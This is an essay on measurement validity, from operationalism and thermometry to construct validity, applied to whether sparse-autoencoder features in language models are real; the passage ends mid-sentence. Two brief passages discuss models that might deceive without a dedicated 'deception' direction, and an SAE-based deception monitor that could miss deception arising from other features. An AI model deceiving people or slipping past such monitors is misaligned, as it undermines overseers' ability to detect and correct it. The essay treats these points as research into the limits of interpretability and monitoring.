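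Measurement error is a more serious difficulty for operationalism. Suppose a surveyor's steel tape is accurate at 20 °C and she uses it at 30 °C. Steel lengthens by about 12 millionths per degree, so the marks on her tape are too far apart and she measures a 10-metre wall as 1.2 mm too short. An operationalist can call this an error because the specified procedure includes a temperature, and she departed from it. He can't say that the specified procedure, performed perfectly, gives the wrong length, though scientists do say such things. Schlesinger's encyclopedia entry *Operationalism* (1967) reports Russell's other point, that scientists call some operations better than others, which has to mean better at capturing something besides the operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Donald Gillies with the corresponding point about validity, that a method is automatically valid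 if it defines its own concept.

### What Bridgman took back

Bridgman gradually weakened his position. By 1938 he admitted that his sentence about concepts and operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He now wrote that to understand a term he needed to know the conditions under which he would use it, a much looser requirement. He also allowed "paper-and-pencil" operations, meaning calculation and logic, so a theoretical quantity needed only an indirect connection to instruments. At a symposium in 1953 he said he felt he had created a Frankenstein and disliked the very word "operationalism". The psychologists who had taken up his idea may have been partly to blame. Koch (1993) complains that they had apparently read little more than the one slogan. According to Schlesinger, critics found the weaker doctrine empty because nobody had ever wanted scientific concepts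 with no bearing on observation.

The most useful qualification was already in Bridgman's 1927 book, which divides the unobservable quantities of physics according to whether any operation *outside the definition* gives evidence of them. Physicists calculate the stress inside a steel beam from the forces on its surface, but they can also detect the effects of stress in other ways. The material deforms, a transparent model shows optical patterns, and the beam breaks if the stress is high enough. Bridgman was therefore willing to call stress physically real. Physicists define the electric field at a point as the force per unit charge on a small test charge placed there. Bridgman could find no way to detect the field except by putting a charge there, which is the same operation that defines it. He wrote that calling the field real on that evidence was either meaningless or "the crassest tautology".

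He knew that nearly every physicist disagreed with him about the field. The test doesn't depend on whether he was right about it, and he gave atoms as an example of something that had passed. Chemists invented atoms to explain why elements combine in constant proportions by weight, and for a long time this was the only evidence for them. Independent evidence then accumulated until physicists were as sure of atoms as of their own hands and feet.

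### How to check the first thermometer

The surveyor who corrects her tape for heat has to know how steel expands with temperature, and whoever worked that out needed a thermometer. Thermometers rely on expansion too. To read a temperature $T$ from the volume $V$ of a fluid, someone has to know the function $V = f(T)$. Finding $f$ by experiment requires measuring $V$ and $T$ together, which already requires a thermometer. Philosophers call this the coordination problem. Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) is a history of how physicists dealt with it.

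The early makers marked the fluid's level in melting ice as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divided the space between evenly:

$$t = 100 \times \frac{V - V_0}{V_{100} - V_0}$$

Here $V_0$ and $V_{100}$ are the volumes at the two fixed points. The formula guarantees that any fluid will read 0 and 100 at those points, but different fluids give different readings in between. If we ignore the expansion of the glass, a water thermometer would read only about 28 at what we now call 50 °C. We know that water is the exception, but nobody in the eighteenth century could look that up.

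In the 1770s, Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which thermometer fluid measures temperature correctly by mixing hot and cold water. Equal weights of water at 0 and 100 degrees should produce a mixture at 50. Of the fluids he tried, mercury gave the reading closest to 50. His argument assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat anywhere on the scale, and he couldn't check that assumption without a thermometer he already trusted.

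In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault looked for a test that didn't need this kind of assumption.

1. An object has only one temperature at a time.
2. So if thermometers of a certain type show the true temperature, any two of them must agree when they are in the same bath, and not only at 0 and 100.
3. Build several thermometers of that type that differ in some respect that shouldn't matter, such as the kind of glass or the density of the gas inside.
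4. Heat them together and compare their readings across the whole range.
5. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, so the type can't serve as a standard as it stands. Nobody needs to know the true temperature to conclude this.

Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, because the reading depends on how the glass expands as well as the mercury. Air thermometers agreed closely even when Regnault varied the density of the air. So he adopted air as his standard, without claiming to have proved that it expands evenly with temperature.

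Some invented numbers show what this test can detect. Suppose that the fluid's apparent expansion is proportional to $T + cT^2$, where $c$ depends partly on the glass. At a true temperature of 50, an instrument will read

$$t = 100 \times \frac{50 + 2500c}{100 + 10000c}$$

At a true temperature of 50 degrees, a thermometer with $c = 0.001$ reads 47.7 and one with $c = 0.0005$ reads 48.8. Regnault would reject this type of thermometer because the two readings disagree, even though he wouldn't know the true temperature. But if both thermometers had $c = 0.001$, both would read 47.7 and the type would pass, despite an error of 2.3 degrees.

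Agreement is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good standard. It is still a much harder test than repeating a reading, because Regnault varied a part of the instrument unrelated to the temperature of the bath.

Physicists also had rough knowledge of heat that didn't come from thermometers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case of Josiah Wedgwood, the English potter, whose kilns were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass. He noticed that clay shrinks at such temperatures and based a new scale on the shrinkage, starting at red heat. A strict operationalist should have been satisfied with this scale, but Wedgwood and his customers weren't, so he converted it to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver as a bridge. The conversion put one of his furnaces at 21,877 °F. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that the figures couldn't be right. They put the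 melting point of silver at about four and a half times the temperature of red heat, but anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red.

Daniell was right (silver melts at about 1,760 °F), and he didn't need a better instrument for kiln temperatures to make his criticism. He relied on ordinary facts, such as the fact that a steady fire doesn't suddenly make things several times hotter. These facts would have been irrelevant if "temperature" had meant only the reading on Wedgwood's clay scale.

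### Cronbach and Meehl's network

Psychologists have no fixed point for anxiety, as melting ice is for temperature. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave them a method that resembles Daniell's more than Regnault's. Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws connect it to things people can observe, others to further constructs, and together they form a "nomological network". To validate a test, a psychologist assumes that it measures the construct, uses the network to predict how the scores will relate to other things, and checks those predictions.

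In their invented example, test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation needs no interpretation, but saying that X measures proneness to anxiety goes further. X might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. So the psychologist collects more results. X correlates 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers, 0.55 with how badly people think when they are getting painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class and career aims are negligible, which counts heavily against the ambition interpretation because ambition should be related to both.

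No single item in the list serves as the standard. Cronbach and Meehl use the thermometer to show how even the original standard can be replaced. People first valued mercury because its expansion agreed with what felt hot. Then they found that mercury gave more regular results than touch, with samples of the same substance melting at nearly the same reading, and eventually physicists had a theory that explained the expansion. If a thermometer and someone's hand disagree today, we trust the thermometer. Teachers' opinions were replaced as the standard in a similar way in intelligence testing. Psychologists first trusted Alfred Binet's scale because it tended to match teachers' judgments, but by 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers called him stupid, psychologists looked for something that had misled the teachers.

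Cronbach and Meehl admit that when two tests of the same construct fail to correlate as predicted, the result doesn't show whether the first test, the second test or the theory is at fault, and that researchers have some freedom in choosing what to revise. Although this freedom can seem to let researchers explain away any bad result, Cronbach and Meehl say that nobody can maintain a claim "in the face of recurrent negative results". They don't say how many negative results it takes to rule a claim out.

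They also warn against some evidence that looks favourable. A correlation can be too high, as when an item on an intelligence test correlates 0.95 with age among schoolchildren. Such an item would be suspect because children of the same age differ in intelligence. Close agreement among a test's questions supports validity only if the theory of the trait predicts it.

They wanted an estimate of how much of the variation in scores the construct accounts for, rather than a verdict of "valid". Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and the theory says that creativity is independent of such knowledge, at least $0.40^2 = 16\%$ of the reliable variation in scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on puzzles that need some creativity, a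 tentative lower limit for creativity's share is $0.60^2 = 36\%$. The estimate is then between 36% and 84%, which is a wide range but more informative than a verdict of "valid".

Few psychologists have followed the advice in full. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that researchers often use the term "construct validity" but rarely test their measures against a network in this quantitative way, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Even when researchers follow the method, two questionnaires may correlate because both are questionnaires. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed their multitrait-multimethod matrix in 1959 to address this problem.

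### Borsboom's two conditions

For Cronbach and Meehl, validity depends on how well the evidence fits together. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought this emphasis was misplaced. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results.

A barometer measures air pressure because air pressure causes its readings. The readings also fall before storms, so they correlate with storms and are useful for predicting them, but the later storm doesn't cause the earlier reading. Correlations alone, however many there are, can't distinguish what the barometer measures from what it predicts.

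A test can fail this definition in two ways, which McCullough (2017) describes in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*. Sometimes we can be fairly sure that a trait exists but not that changes in it cause changes in the device. In other cases it isn't clear that the trait exists at all, and if it doesn't, no device can measure it. On this view validity is a fact about the world, so a test could be valid even if nobody has evidence for it, or invalid despite excellent evidence.

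In an earlier paper, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, the same three psychologists had argued that much of their field's mathematics needs a realist reading anyway. (A latent variable here is an unobserved quantity in a statistical model of test answers. It has nothing to do with the latents of a sparse autoencoder.) In the simplest model, a person's answer to question $j$ is

$$x_j = \lambda_j \theta + \varepsilon_j$$

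where $\theta$ is the latent variable, $\lambda_j$ says how strongly it affects the answer, and $\varepsilon_j$ is everything else. The model explains why the answers correlate: they all depend on $\theta$. If $\theta$ were only shorthand for the answers themselves, it would be hard to see how it could explain them.

As it stands, the causal condition would make a printed vocabulary test a valid test of eyesight, because eyesight exists and differences in it cause some differences in scores. To exclude such cases, we need to know how the attribute produces the answers and how much of the variation in scores it causes. Cronbach and Meehl had already recommended watching people take the test for this reason. If pupils get many answers wrong on a mathematics test because they misread the questions, a low score may reflect poor reading rather than weak mathematics.

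Finding out whether the attribute exists is a harder problem. Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity requires the attribute to exist but gives no procedure for checking that it does. They might fairly answer that a definition of validity shouldn't have to supply a research method.

### Maul's nonsense questionnaires

In the three studies reported in *Rethinking Traditional Methods of Survey Validation* (2017), Andrew Maul, a researcher in educational measurement, tested how easily a questionnaire that measures nothing can pass the usual checks. In the first, he took an existing questionnaire about whether people believe that intelligence can change and replaced the word "intelligence" with "gavagai", a word that the philosopher W. V. Quine made up for a thought experiment about translation. In the second, he replaced the statements with lorem ipsum, the garbled Latin that designers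 use as filler. In the third, he removed the text altogether, so people had to agree or disagree with blank items.

Maul then ran the standard checks. He calculated reliability coefficients, used factor analysis to see whether the answers seemed to reflect a common dimension, and correlated the scores with other measures. The results looked favourable, even though he had designed the questionnaires to be impossible to interpret.

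It isn't hard to see how this could happen. Suppose that people differ in how readily they tick "agree", whatever the question. Person $i$'s answer to item $j$ is then

$$x_{ij} = a_i + e_{ij}$$

where $a_i$ is that person's tendency to agree and $e_{ij}$ is random variation. The correlation between any two items is

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_e}$$

and for $k$ such items the usual reliability coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, is

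$$\alpha = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

If the tendency to agree accounts for half of the variation, $r$ is 0.5, and eight items give an alpha of 0.89, which most journals would accept. (These figures are illustrative, not Maul's.) Factor analysis would find a single dimension, the tendency to agree. The scores might well correlate with those from a real questionnaire too, since people probably tend to agree with the items on both.

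The gavagai study can be read another way. Someone who sees a statement about whether people can change their gavagai may take it to be some personal trait and, reasonably, answer according to what she believes about traits in general. This reading can't explain the results for the blank items.

These checks had little chance of detecting the problem, so passing them is weak evidence even when the questions do mean something, though this doesn't show that real questionnaires measure nothing. Maul partly blames operationalist habits, which encourage researchers to think they needn't define an attribute apart from the test.

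### What would count as failure

Whether Maul's blank questionnaire could count as a measure of "belief in gavagai" depends on which view of measurement we take.

| View | A validation fails when | The blank questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Strict operationalism (Bridgman's 1927 slogan) | Never, provided that people follow the procedure correctly | Valid by definition, since "belief in gavagai" is just the name of the score |
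| Regnault's agreement test | Instruments of the same type give different results | Passes if several blank forms give people the same scores |
| Cronbach and Meehl's network | Predictions from the theory fail repeatedly | Never gets started, since there is no theory of gavagai to make predictions |
| Borsboom and colleagues' realism | The attribute doesn't exist, or doesn't cause the scores | Invalid for belief in gavagai, though perhaps valid for the tendency to agree |

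Regnault's row is a little unfair to him, because he would surely have varied more than the number of blank pages. If he had reversed the order of the answer boxes, people with a real tendency to agree would have followed the word "agree" to its new position, but the scores of people who always tick the right-hand box would have changed, and the instrument would have failed. How much an agreement test can reveal depends on what the researcher thinks to vary.

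The operationalist's row is fair to the slogan but less fair to Bridgman. He asked whether any operation outside the definitions of stress and the electric field gives evidence of them. No such operation gives evidence of gavagai. Bridgman's question also partly fills a gap in the realist definition. Borsboom and colleagues require the attribute to exist, but the definition gives no way to tell whether it does, and independent ways of detecting it are about the best evidence anyone has proposed. Physicists had to wait a long time for such evidence of atoms. Until then, chemists who used atoms to explain combining weights could not have told from the weights alone whether atoms existed.

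## Whether learned features exist apart from the methods that find them

Many interpretability researchers hope that features will turn out to be real, as atoms did. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares features to subatomic particles, which scientists can't see and have to posit before they can discover them. The comparison works only if a network contains something that an SAE could get wrong. That depends partly on what "feature" means, which researchers have never agreed on.

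### Definitions of "feature"

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that gave SAE research much of its theory, discusses several definitions of a feature. The most permissive counts any function of the input. A latent's activation is a function of the input, so under this definition every latent is a feature, even in an SAE with random weights, and no evidence could show otherwise. Elhage and colleagues rejected this definition for a different reason. They thought "cat" and "car" were features in a way that "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" were not, although all four are functions of the input.

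Elhage and colleagues also considered defining features as concepts that people can understand. A latent would fail this definition if nobody could say what the texts that activate it have in common. But AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, may rely on chemical regularities that no chemist has noticed, and the researchers didn't want to exclude those. The definition also doesn't require the network to use a feature. A latent that tracked rhyming couplets perfectly would meet it even if no later layer used that latent.

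The definition they preferred, without much attachment, is that a feature is a property for which a large enough network would reliably set aside a neuron. For a property $p$, this means that

$$\text{there is a size } N \text{ such that } P(\text{neuron for } p \mid \text{network of size } n) \approx 1 \text{ for all } n > N$$

Suppose someone claims that "legal disclaimer", the label of some latent, is a feature in this sense. A researcher then trains a network ten times larger and finds no legal-disclaimer neuron. No finite number of such failures can refute the claim, because each network may have been too small, but a trend can make it more or less plausible. The claim becomes more plausible if the share of networks with such a neuron rises from 10% to 40% to 80% as they grow, and less plausible if the share stays at zero over a thousandfold increase in size. Elhage and colleagues themselves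 called this definition "slightly circular".

Some of the confusion comes from using "feature" for two things. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the word sometimes refers to a part of the network, which philosophers call the vehicle, and sometimes to what that part is about, which they call the content. The Golden Gate Bridge exists whether or not anyone trains an SAE, so nobody doubts the content. People disagree about whether the vehicle, a distinct internal state for the bridge, existed in Claude 3 Sonnet before Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE on its activations.

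### Two dictionaries for the same activations

The disagreement is easiest to see when two SAEs trained on the same activations return different dictionaries, which happens even when they differ only in their random starting weights. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes a simple version in which one SAE is larger than the other.

Imagine a network that reads texts about red, blue and green circles and squares. Its activations on each text are the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, all of length one and perpendicular to each other:

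$$x = c_{\text{colour}} + s_{\text{shape}}$$

Dictionary A has five latents, for red, blue, green, circle and square. Dictionary B has six, one for each pair of colour and shape. For a text about a red circle, A adds two directions, while B uses a single direction along $c_{\text{red}} + s_{\text{circle}}$. Both reconstruct $x$ perfectly, but the usual sparsity penalty is lower for B. A has two activations of 1, which give a penalty of $2\lambda$, while B has one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which gives about $1.41\lambda$.

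Replacing the network's activations with either dictionary's reconstruction changes nothing, so a faithfulness score based on that replacement can't separate A from B. I could have described the same activations as a list of six vectors, one for each coloured shape, so describing them as sums of colours and shapes doesn't show that A is correct.

### Explanations that are already in the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say that at most one of these dictionaries describes what the network does. They argue that a network that generalises to new data has learned structure from the world, so its internal computations amount to an explanation of its outputs. They call this the "ur-explanation", and a researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

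A correct account of how a system works must do more than predict its outputs. One calculator might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another computes $100 \times 101 / 2$. Both display 5,050. The formula predicts the first calculator's output perfectly, but it is the wrong account of how that calculator works because it leaves out the running totals 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on.

The main argument for realism is in an appendix to the preprint of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. There, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories were far from the truth. They argue that neural networks also make accurate predictions about unseen data, so their internals probably correspond to things in the world. They then apply the argument to interpretability.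 If a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations behave like representations when she intervenes on them, it would be a miracle if her explanation did not resemble the network's own. They conclude that we should be realists about features and that the ur-explanation is unique.

The argument makes it plausible that a successful network contains *some* structure that tracks the world. It does much less for uniqueness. Perfect reconstruction is just as likely if the network works with colours and shapes as it is if the network works with coloured shapes:

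$$\frac{P(\text{perfect reconstruction} \mid \text{A is right})}{P(\text{perfect reconstruction} \mid \text{B is right})} = 1$$

Their formal definition of explanatory faithfulness has the same limitation. It requires the activations that an explanation predicts at each layer to match the real ones closely, and both dictionaries meet this requirement. Real SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, but two reconstructions that are each within $\epsilon$ of the true activations are within $2\epsilon$ of each other, however different the dictionaries are.

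Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that a dictionary for one layer is only part of an explanation. A full explanation must also cover how each layer produces the next, and one dictionary might make those steps much simpler than another would. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), tries to establish what should decide such cases. It starts from a real example in which two research groups proposed incompatible mechanisms for how the same model performs an algorithmic task. The paper proposes judging explanations by a list of virtues, including accuracy, simplicity and success on new data.

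Simplicity doesn't settle the toy case because, as they acknowledge, different measures of it can rank explanations differently. A has fewer latents, five to B's six. But B needs fewer bits to record which latents are active, since choosing one latent out of six takes $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits and choosing any two out of five takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$. If the code uses the fact that every text has exactly one colour and one shape, A needs only $\log_2 3 + \log_2 2 \approx 2.6$ bits, the same as B.

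Another virtue on the list, which comes from the physicist David Deutsch, is that a good explanation should be hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as being at a local maximum of

$$hv(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. No small edit to such an explanation improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. But a landscape can have many peaks, so two quite different dictionaries could both be hard to vary.

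*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) further challenges the uniqueness claim by reporting that many incompatible explanations of one behaviour can coexist, even when each must align causally with the network's internal states. The paper considers judging explanations by their usefulness instead of their truth. A realist can reply that the criteria were too weak, as they would be if someone judged the two calculators by their displays. That reply works if she can name a stronger criterion that only one explanation meets. If many incompatible explanations met every criterion anyone proposed, she would have little reason left to believe in a unique one.

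Ayonrinde and Jaburi's realism is also modest. They accept that using an SAE involves theoretical assumptions. Anyone who uses one assumes that features are sparse and linear, and anyone who keeps only the $k$ largest activations assumes that an activation is rarely both small and important. They also accept that the best explanation depends on what a researcher wants to do with it. They think our assumptions affect how we describe the network's own explanation, but not the explanation itself.

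### The strong feature hypothesis

The strong feature hypothesis is a more specific kind of realism. It holds that a network computes entirely with directions, and that each direction has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation. A long enough list of these directions and their meanings would therefore describe the network completely. This would be very convenient for safety, because a developer could search the list for anything dangerous. Larger dictionaries have also repeatedly included recognisable concepts that smaller ones lacked, which encourages the hope that a complete list is mainly a matter of scale.

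Finding many such directions shows that many exist, but gives little evidence about whether the model contains anything else. A computer program that repeats a step ten times, for example, may keep a count of the repetitions. The count is real and the program depends on it, yet it may correspond to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who collected every input on which the count reached seven might see nothing that they had in common. If a language model had an internal variable like this, a standard labelling pipeline would probably rate the latent for it as uninterpretable.

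A system can also behave as if it followed a rule without storing the rule anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess programmer who says that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark can be true, and useful to an opponent, even if no line of the code contains that rule, because the tendency comes from many other instructions acting together. A language model might likewise tend to deceive without having a direction that represents deception. The inactive "deception" latents in DeLeeuw and colleagues' lying games are consistent with this, though bad labels would also explain them.

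Scaling up SAEs is not enough to defend the hypothesis. An SAE with as many latents as training texts could assign one latent to each text. It would reconstruct every text perfectly with one latent active at a time, and its dictionary would be a copy of the dataset.

Someone who holds the strong feature hypothesis might accept both A and B by saying that colours, shapes and coloured shapes are all features, and that each dictionary is incomplete. But "small red circle" and "small red circle in a geometry lesson" would then have an equal claim to be features, and the list would never end. She would do better to predict that separately trained dictionaries will overlap more and more as SAEs improve. Sceptics should become less doubtful if the overlap grows, and she should become less confident if it stays low.

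### Looking for features in the weights

StefanHex, in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, worries that SAEs may find structure in a dataset that researchers then mistake for structure in the model. Suppose developers train a language model on text that excludes Wikipedia, and someone then trains an SAE on the model's activations on Wikipedia text. The SAE will probably learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax because this helps it reconstruct the activations, even though nothing in the model's training would have led it to dedicate a direction to that syntax.

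I'm not sure this example

 proves much, a critic might reply, because the model has met brackets, numbers and references elsewhere and may handle Wikipedia's syntax by combining them. The latent would then stand for a real combination. That reply concedes StefanHex's point, though, since the model's own units would be the brackets and references.

The difference could matter for monitoring. An SAE trained on a model's activations while the model plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk might yield a latent for "strategic deception" even if the model has no such feature. The model's deception in those games may instead come from a feature for power dynamics, together with others. The latent would detect deception in the games, but a monitor built on it would miss deception that the power-dynamics feature caused elsewhere.

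StefanHex wants features to be recognisable from the model's weights, and proposes a test. Someone is given a mix of five directions from an SAE and five invented ones with similar properties, and must pick out the SAE's five without access to the dataset, though they may use a single prompt. There are 252 ways to choose five directions from ten, so a random guess has about a 0.4% chance of being entirely right. An SAE's training does not guarantee that it will pass.

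In the toy case, the weights of the next layer might separate A from B. Suppose that layer contains a neuron that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(c_{\text{red}} \cdot x + s_{\text{circle}} \cdot x - 1.5\right)$$

The neuron outputs 0.5 on a red circle. On a red square or a blue circle, the sum inside the brackets is −0.5, so it outputs zero. This neuron treats a red circle as a single feature, as B does. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(c_{\text{red}} \cdot x)$ responds to anything red and fits A better. If the next layer had only one kind of neuron, StefanHex would have good reason to prefer the matching dictionary. A real network might well have both kinds, and then neither dictionary would fully describe what the next layer responds to.

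StefanHex does not object to treating SAEs as a useful tool for describing and steering activations, but wants evidence from the weights for the stronger claim that the model itself understands the world through SAE features.

### Why a sum need not have meaningful parts

An SAE rebuilds an activation vector by adding directions together, but this does not show that the vector consists of those directions. Grindrod, a philosopher of language, illustrates this with an analogy. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many columns would be duplicates, and many words could be rebuilt by recombining them. The columns are parts of the printed words, but you could learn nothing from them about what the words mean.

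Grindrod's argument is about word meanings, so it bears only indirectly on whether features exist. He defends a form of holism, on which a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. Holism would look wrong if word meanings were sums of SAE latents, because "king" would then get its meaning from parts such as "royal" and "masculine" rather than from its closeness to "queen" and "prince".

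Grindrod examines whether real latents could play that role. For the word "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*, four latents in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary contribute noticeably. One responds to forms of "grow", at 45% of its maximum activation. The others respond to "-ing" endings, to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and to verbs involving the body, at between 8% and 15% of their maximums. The latents do describe how the word is used in that sentence, but the "grow" latent carries nearly all of the word's core meaning, so the decomposition hardly breaks that meaning down. Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean.

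Sparsity also produces odd units. If one latent responds to women's names and another to "Lily", both are active whenever "Lily" appears. An SAE can reduce the number of active latents by making the general one respond only to women's names other than "Lily", which doesn't seem like a basic part of meaning. Grindrod also samples latents from a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, whose training encourages some latents to be more general. He finds that these still fall short of basic meanings, but accepts that better methods might find such meanings.

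The disagreement between A and B therefore doesn't threaten Grindrod's holism. Both dictionaries reconstruct the same activations, so a red circle stays closer to a red square than to a blue square in either. For Grindrod, two spaces capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, and here all the neighbours are the same. He treats latents as meaningful units on a par with words and accepts that successful steering suggests they have a causal role. He doesn't conclude that they are unreal.

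### Patterns that earn their keep

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a reason to accept both dictionaries. Dennett argued that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list, and so lets someone make predictions with less computation. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Groups of five cells called gliders drift diagonally across the grid. Gliders aren't part of the rule, but someone who tracks them can predict much of what will happen without calculating the state of every cell.

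We can apply this idea to an SAE by counting bits. Suppose that each activation vector has 2,000 numbers, recorded at 8 bits each, for a total of 16,000 bits. An SAE with 16,384 latents uses 50 of them per vector and leaves 20% of the variance unexplained. Recording which latents are active takes 14 bits each, and recording their strengths takes another 8. In return, the remaining errors are smaller than the original numbers, so recording them to the same precision takes about 1.16 fewer bits per number. The saving per vector is roughly

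$$\frac{2000}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{0.2} - 50\,(14 + 8) \approx 2322 - 1100 = 1222 \text{ bits}$$

That saving is only about 8%, and the dictionary itself takes up 262 million bits, so using it reduces the total only after about 215,000 vectors. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the errors have roughly the same distribution as the original numbers, on a smaller scale. A dictionary that captured only the quirks of its training data would save fewer bits on new text, or none, and on Dennett's view we should then stop calling its patterns real.

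Dennett considered two people who see different patterns in the same data, each pattern with its own share of noise. If both people can make money by betting on their predictions, he thought, there need be no further fact about which pattern is the true one, and both can be real. The drawback is that this standard for being real is fairly easy to meet. Many statistical summaries of a network's activations would allow a slightly shorter description of those activations, but few people would want to call all of these summaries features of the network.

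Williams and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the philosophy of biology. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the single correct level. Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should likewise stop assuming that a network has one true decomposition. Larger SAEs often split one latent into several narrower ones, which looks like a defect only if one expects a unique answer. Williams and colleagues would choose between A and B according to the task. For example, A would be more convenient for changing the colours in a model's answers.

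The comparison with cells and organs works well for the toy case because every coloured shape is made up of a colour and a shape, just as organs consist of cells. But two SAEs with different starting weights are at the same level, and there may be no way to translate one dictionary into the other. If there isn't, the comparison doesn't explain why both dictionaries should be accepted.

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, goes further and argues that neuroscientists can use representations to explain things without first defining what a representation is. He imagines finding a computer on a beach. You would probably describe its circuits as adding numbers or combining truth values, because this helps you work out which part causes what. The description projects a familiar structure onto an unfamiliar machine, and it succeeds if the machine's causes and effects fit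 that structure. For SAEs, the question would then be whether dictionary A accurately models the network's causal structure, rather than whether "red" is really a feature.

The Mechanistic Validity website is closer to ordinary realism, since it accepts that many of the features an SAE constructs may be real. Under this moderate realism, dictionaries A and B would both receive one of the site's lower verdicts for now. If interventions supported one dictionary over the other, its verdict would rise.

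### Definitions that a latent can fail

Operational definitions don't have to guarantee their own success. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed criteria in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) for when a pattern of activations $h(x)$ represents a property $Z$. Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase them as three criteria.

- Information: the activations carry information about $Z$, so that someone could train a successful probe for it.
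- Use: if a researcher removes that information, the model does worse at tasks that depend on $Z$.
- Misrepresentation: if she patches the information into the activations for a text without $Z$, the model becomes predictably more likely to treat the text as having $Z$.

A researcher can still make the first criterion trivial by defining $Z$ as "latent $k$ is active". But that doesn't make the other two trivial, because the definition doesn't determine what the model does when she removes or inserts the information.

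The misrepresentation criterion is the most useful of the three for questions about circularity, since it allows the *model* to be wrong. If a latent labelled "deception" is active on sarcastic texts, as in the earlier example, either the label is wrong or the model has mistaken sarcasm for deception. A strict operationalist can't draw this distinction, but someone following Harding can look at what the model does next. If it warns the user that the sarcastic writer is trying to fool people, it has probably misread the sarcasm. If it explains the joke, the label is probably wrong.

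Harding's criteria don't require a unique dictionary, so in the toy case "red" in A and "red circle" in B could both meet them, each for its own property. The criteria do require care with properties that occur together, because removing "red circle" also removes red and circle, and the model might do worse for that reason alone. Williams and colleagues mention Harding's related argument that erasing information by repeatedly removing the directions that probes find can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from confounding content.

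*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four criteria for the more demanding claim that a researcher has found what a model believes: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The representation should usually be right where we would expect the model to know the answer. It should be logically consistent, so a readout that gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.95 and its negation 0.90 fails, since the two should add up to 1. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should act on it.

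Levinstein and Herrmann developed these criteria after criticising earlier work in which several groups trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. One group described the result as extracting the model's "internal belief". Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probes generalised poorly, and raised the philosophical objection that information counts as a belief only if the model uses it. According to Williams and colleagues, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded by building new datasets and testing whether the directions they found affected the model's outputs.

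Herrmann and Levinstein treat the criteria as matters of degree. If two SAEs gave different latents for truth, one more accurate on geography and the other more uniform across subjects, Herrmann and Levinstein could call each belief-like to some extent without deciding which was the belief. They would revise the comparison if new subjects or interventions changed the scores.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) takes an openly behaviourist approach. The prompt is the stimulus, the model's output is the response, and a latent gets its meaning from its place in the causal chain between them. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and studied how it chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are" after prompts like "the men in the park". Removing latents for plurality from the subject noun made the model switch to singular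 verbs, and adding them to singular nouns made it switch to plural verbs. Latents for the singular had less effect. They infer that the model may mark only the plural and treat the singular as the default, and they report similar results for two larger models.

The result shows how a behaviourist can dispute a latent's label, because a latent may be active on every singular noun and still have little effect on whether the model produces singular verbs.

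For a behaviourist, A and B may differ only in notation. To change a red square into a blue one, a researcher with A turns off "red" and turns on "blue". With B she turns off "red square" and turns on "blue square". The two edits to the activations are identical:

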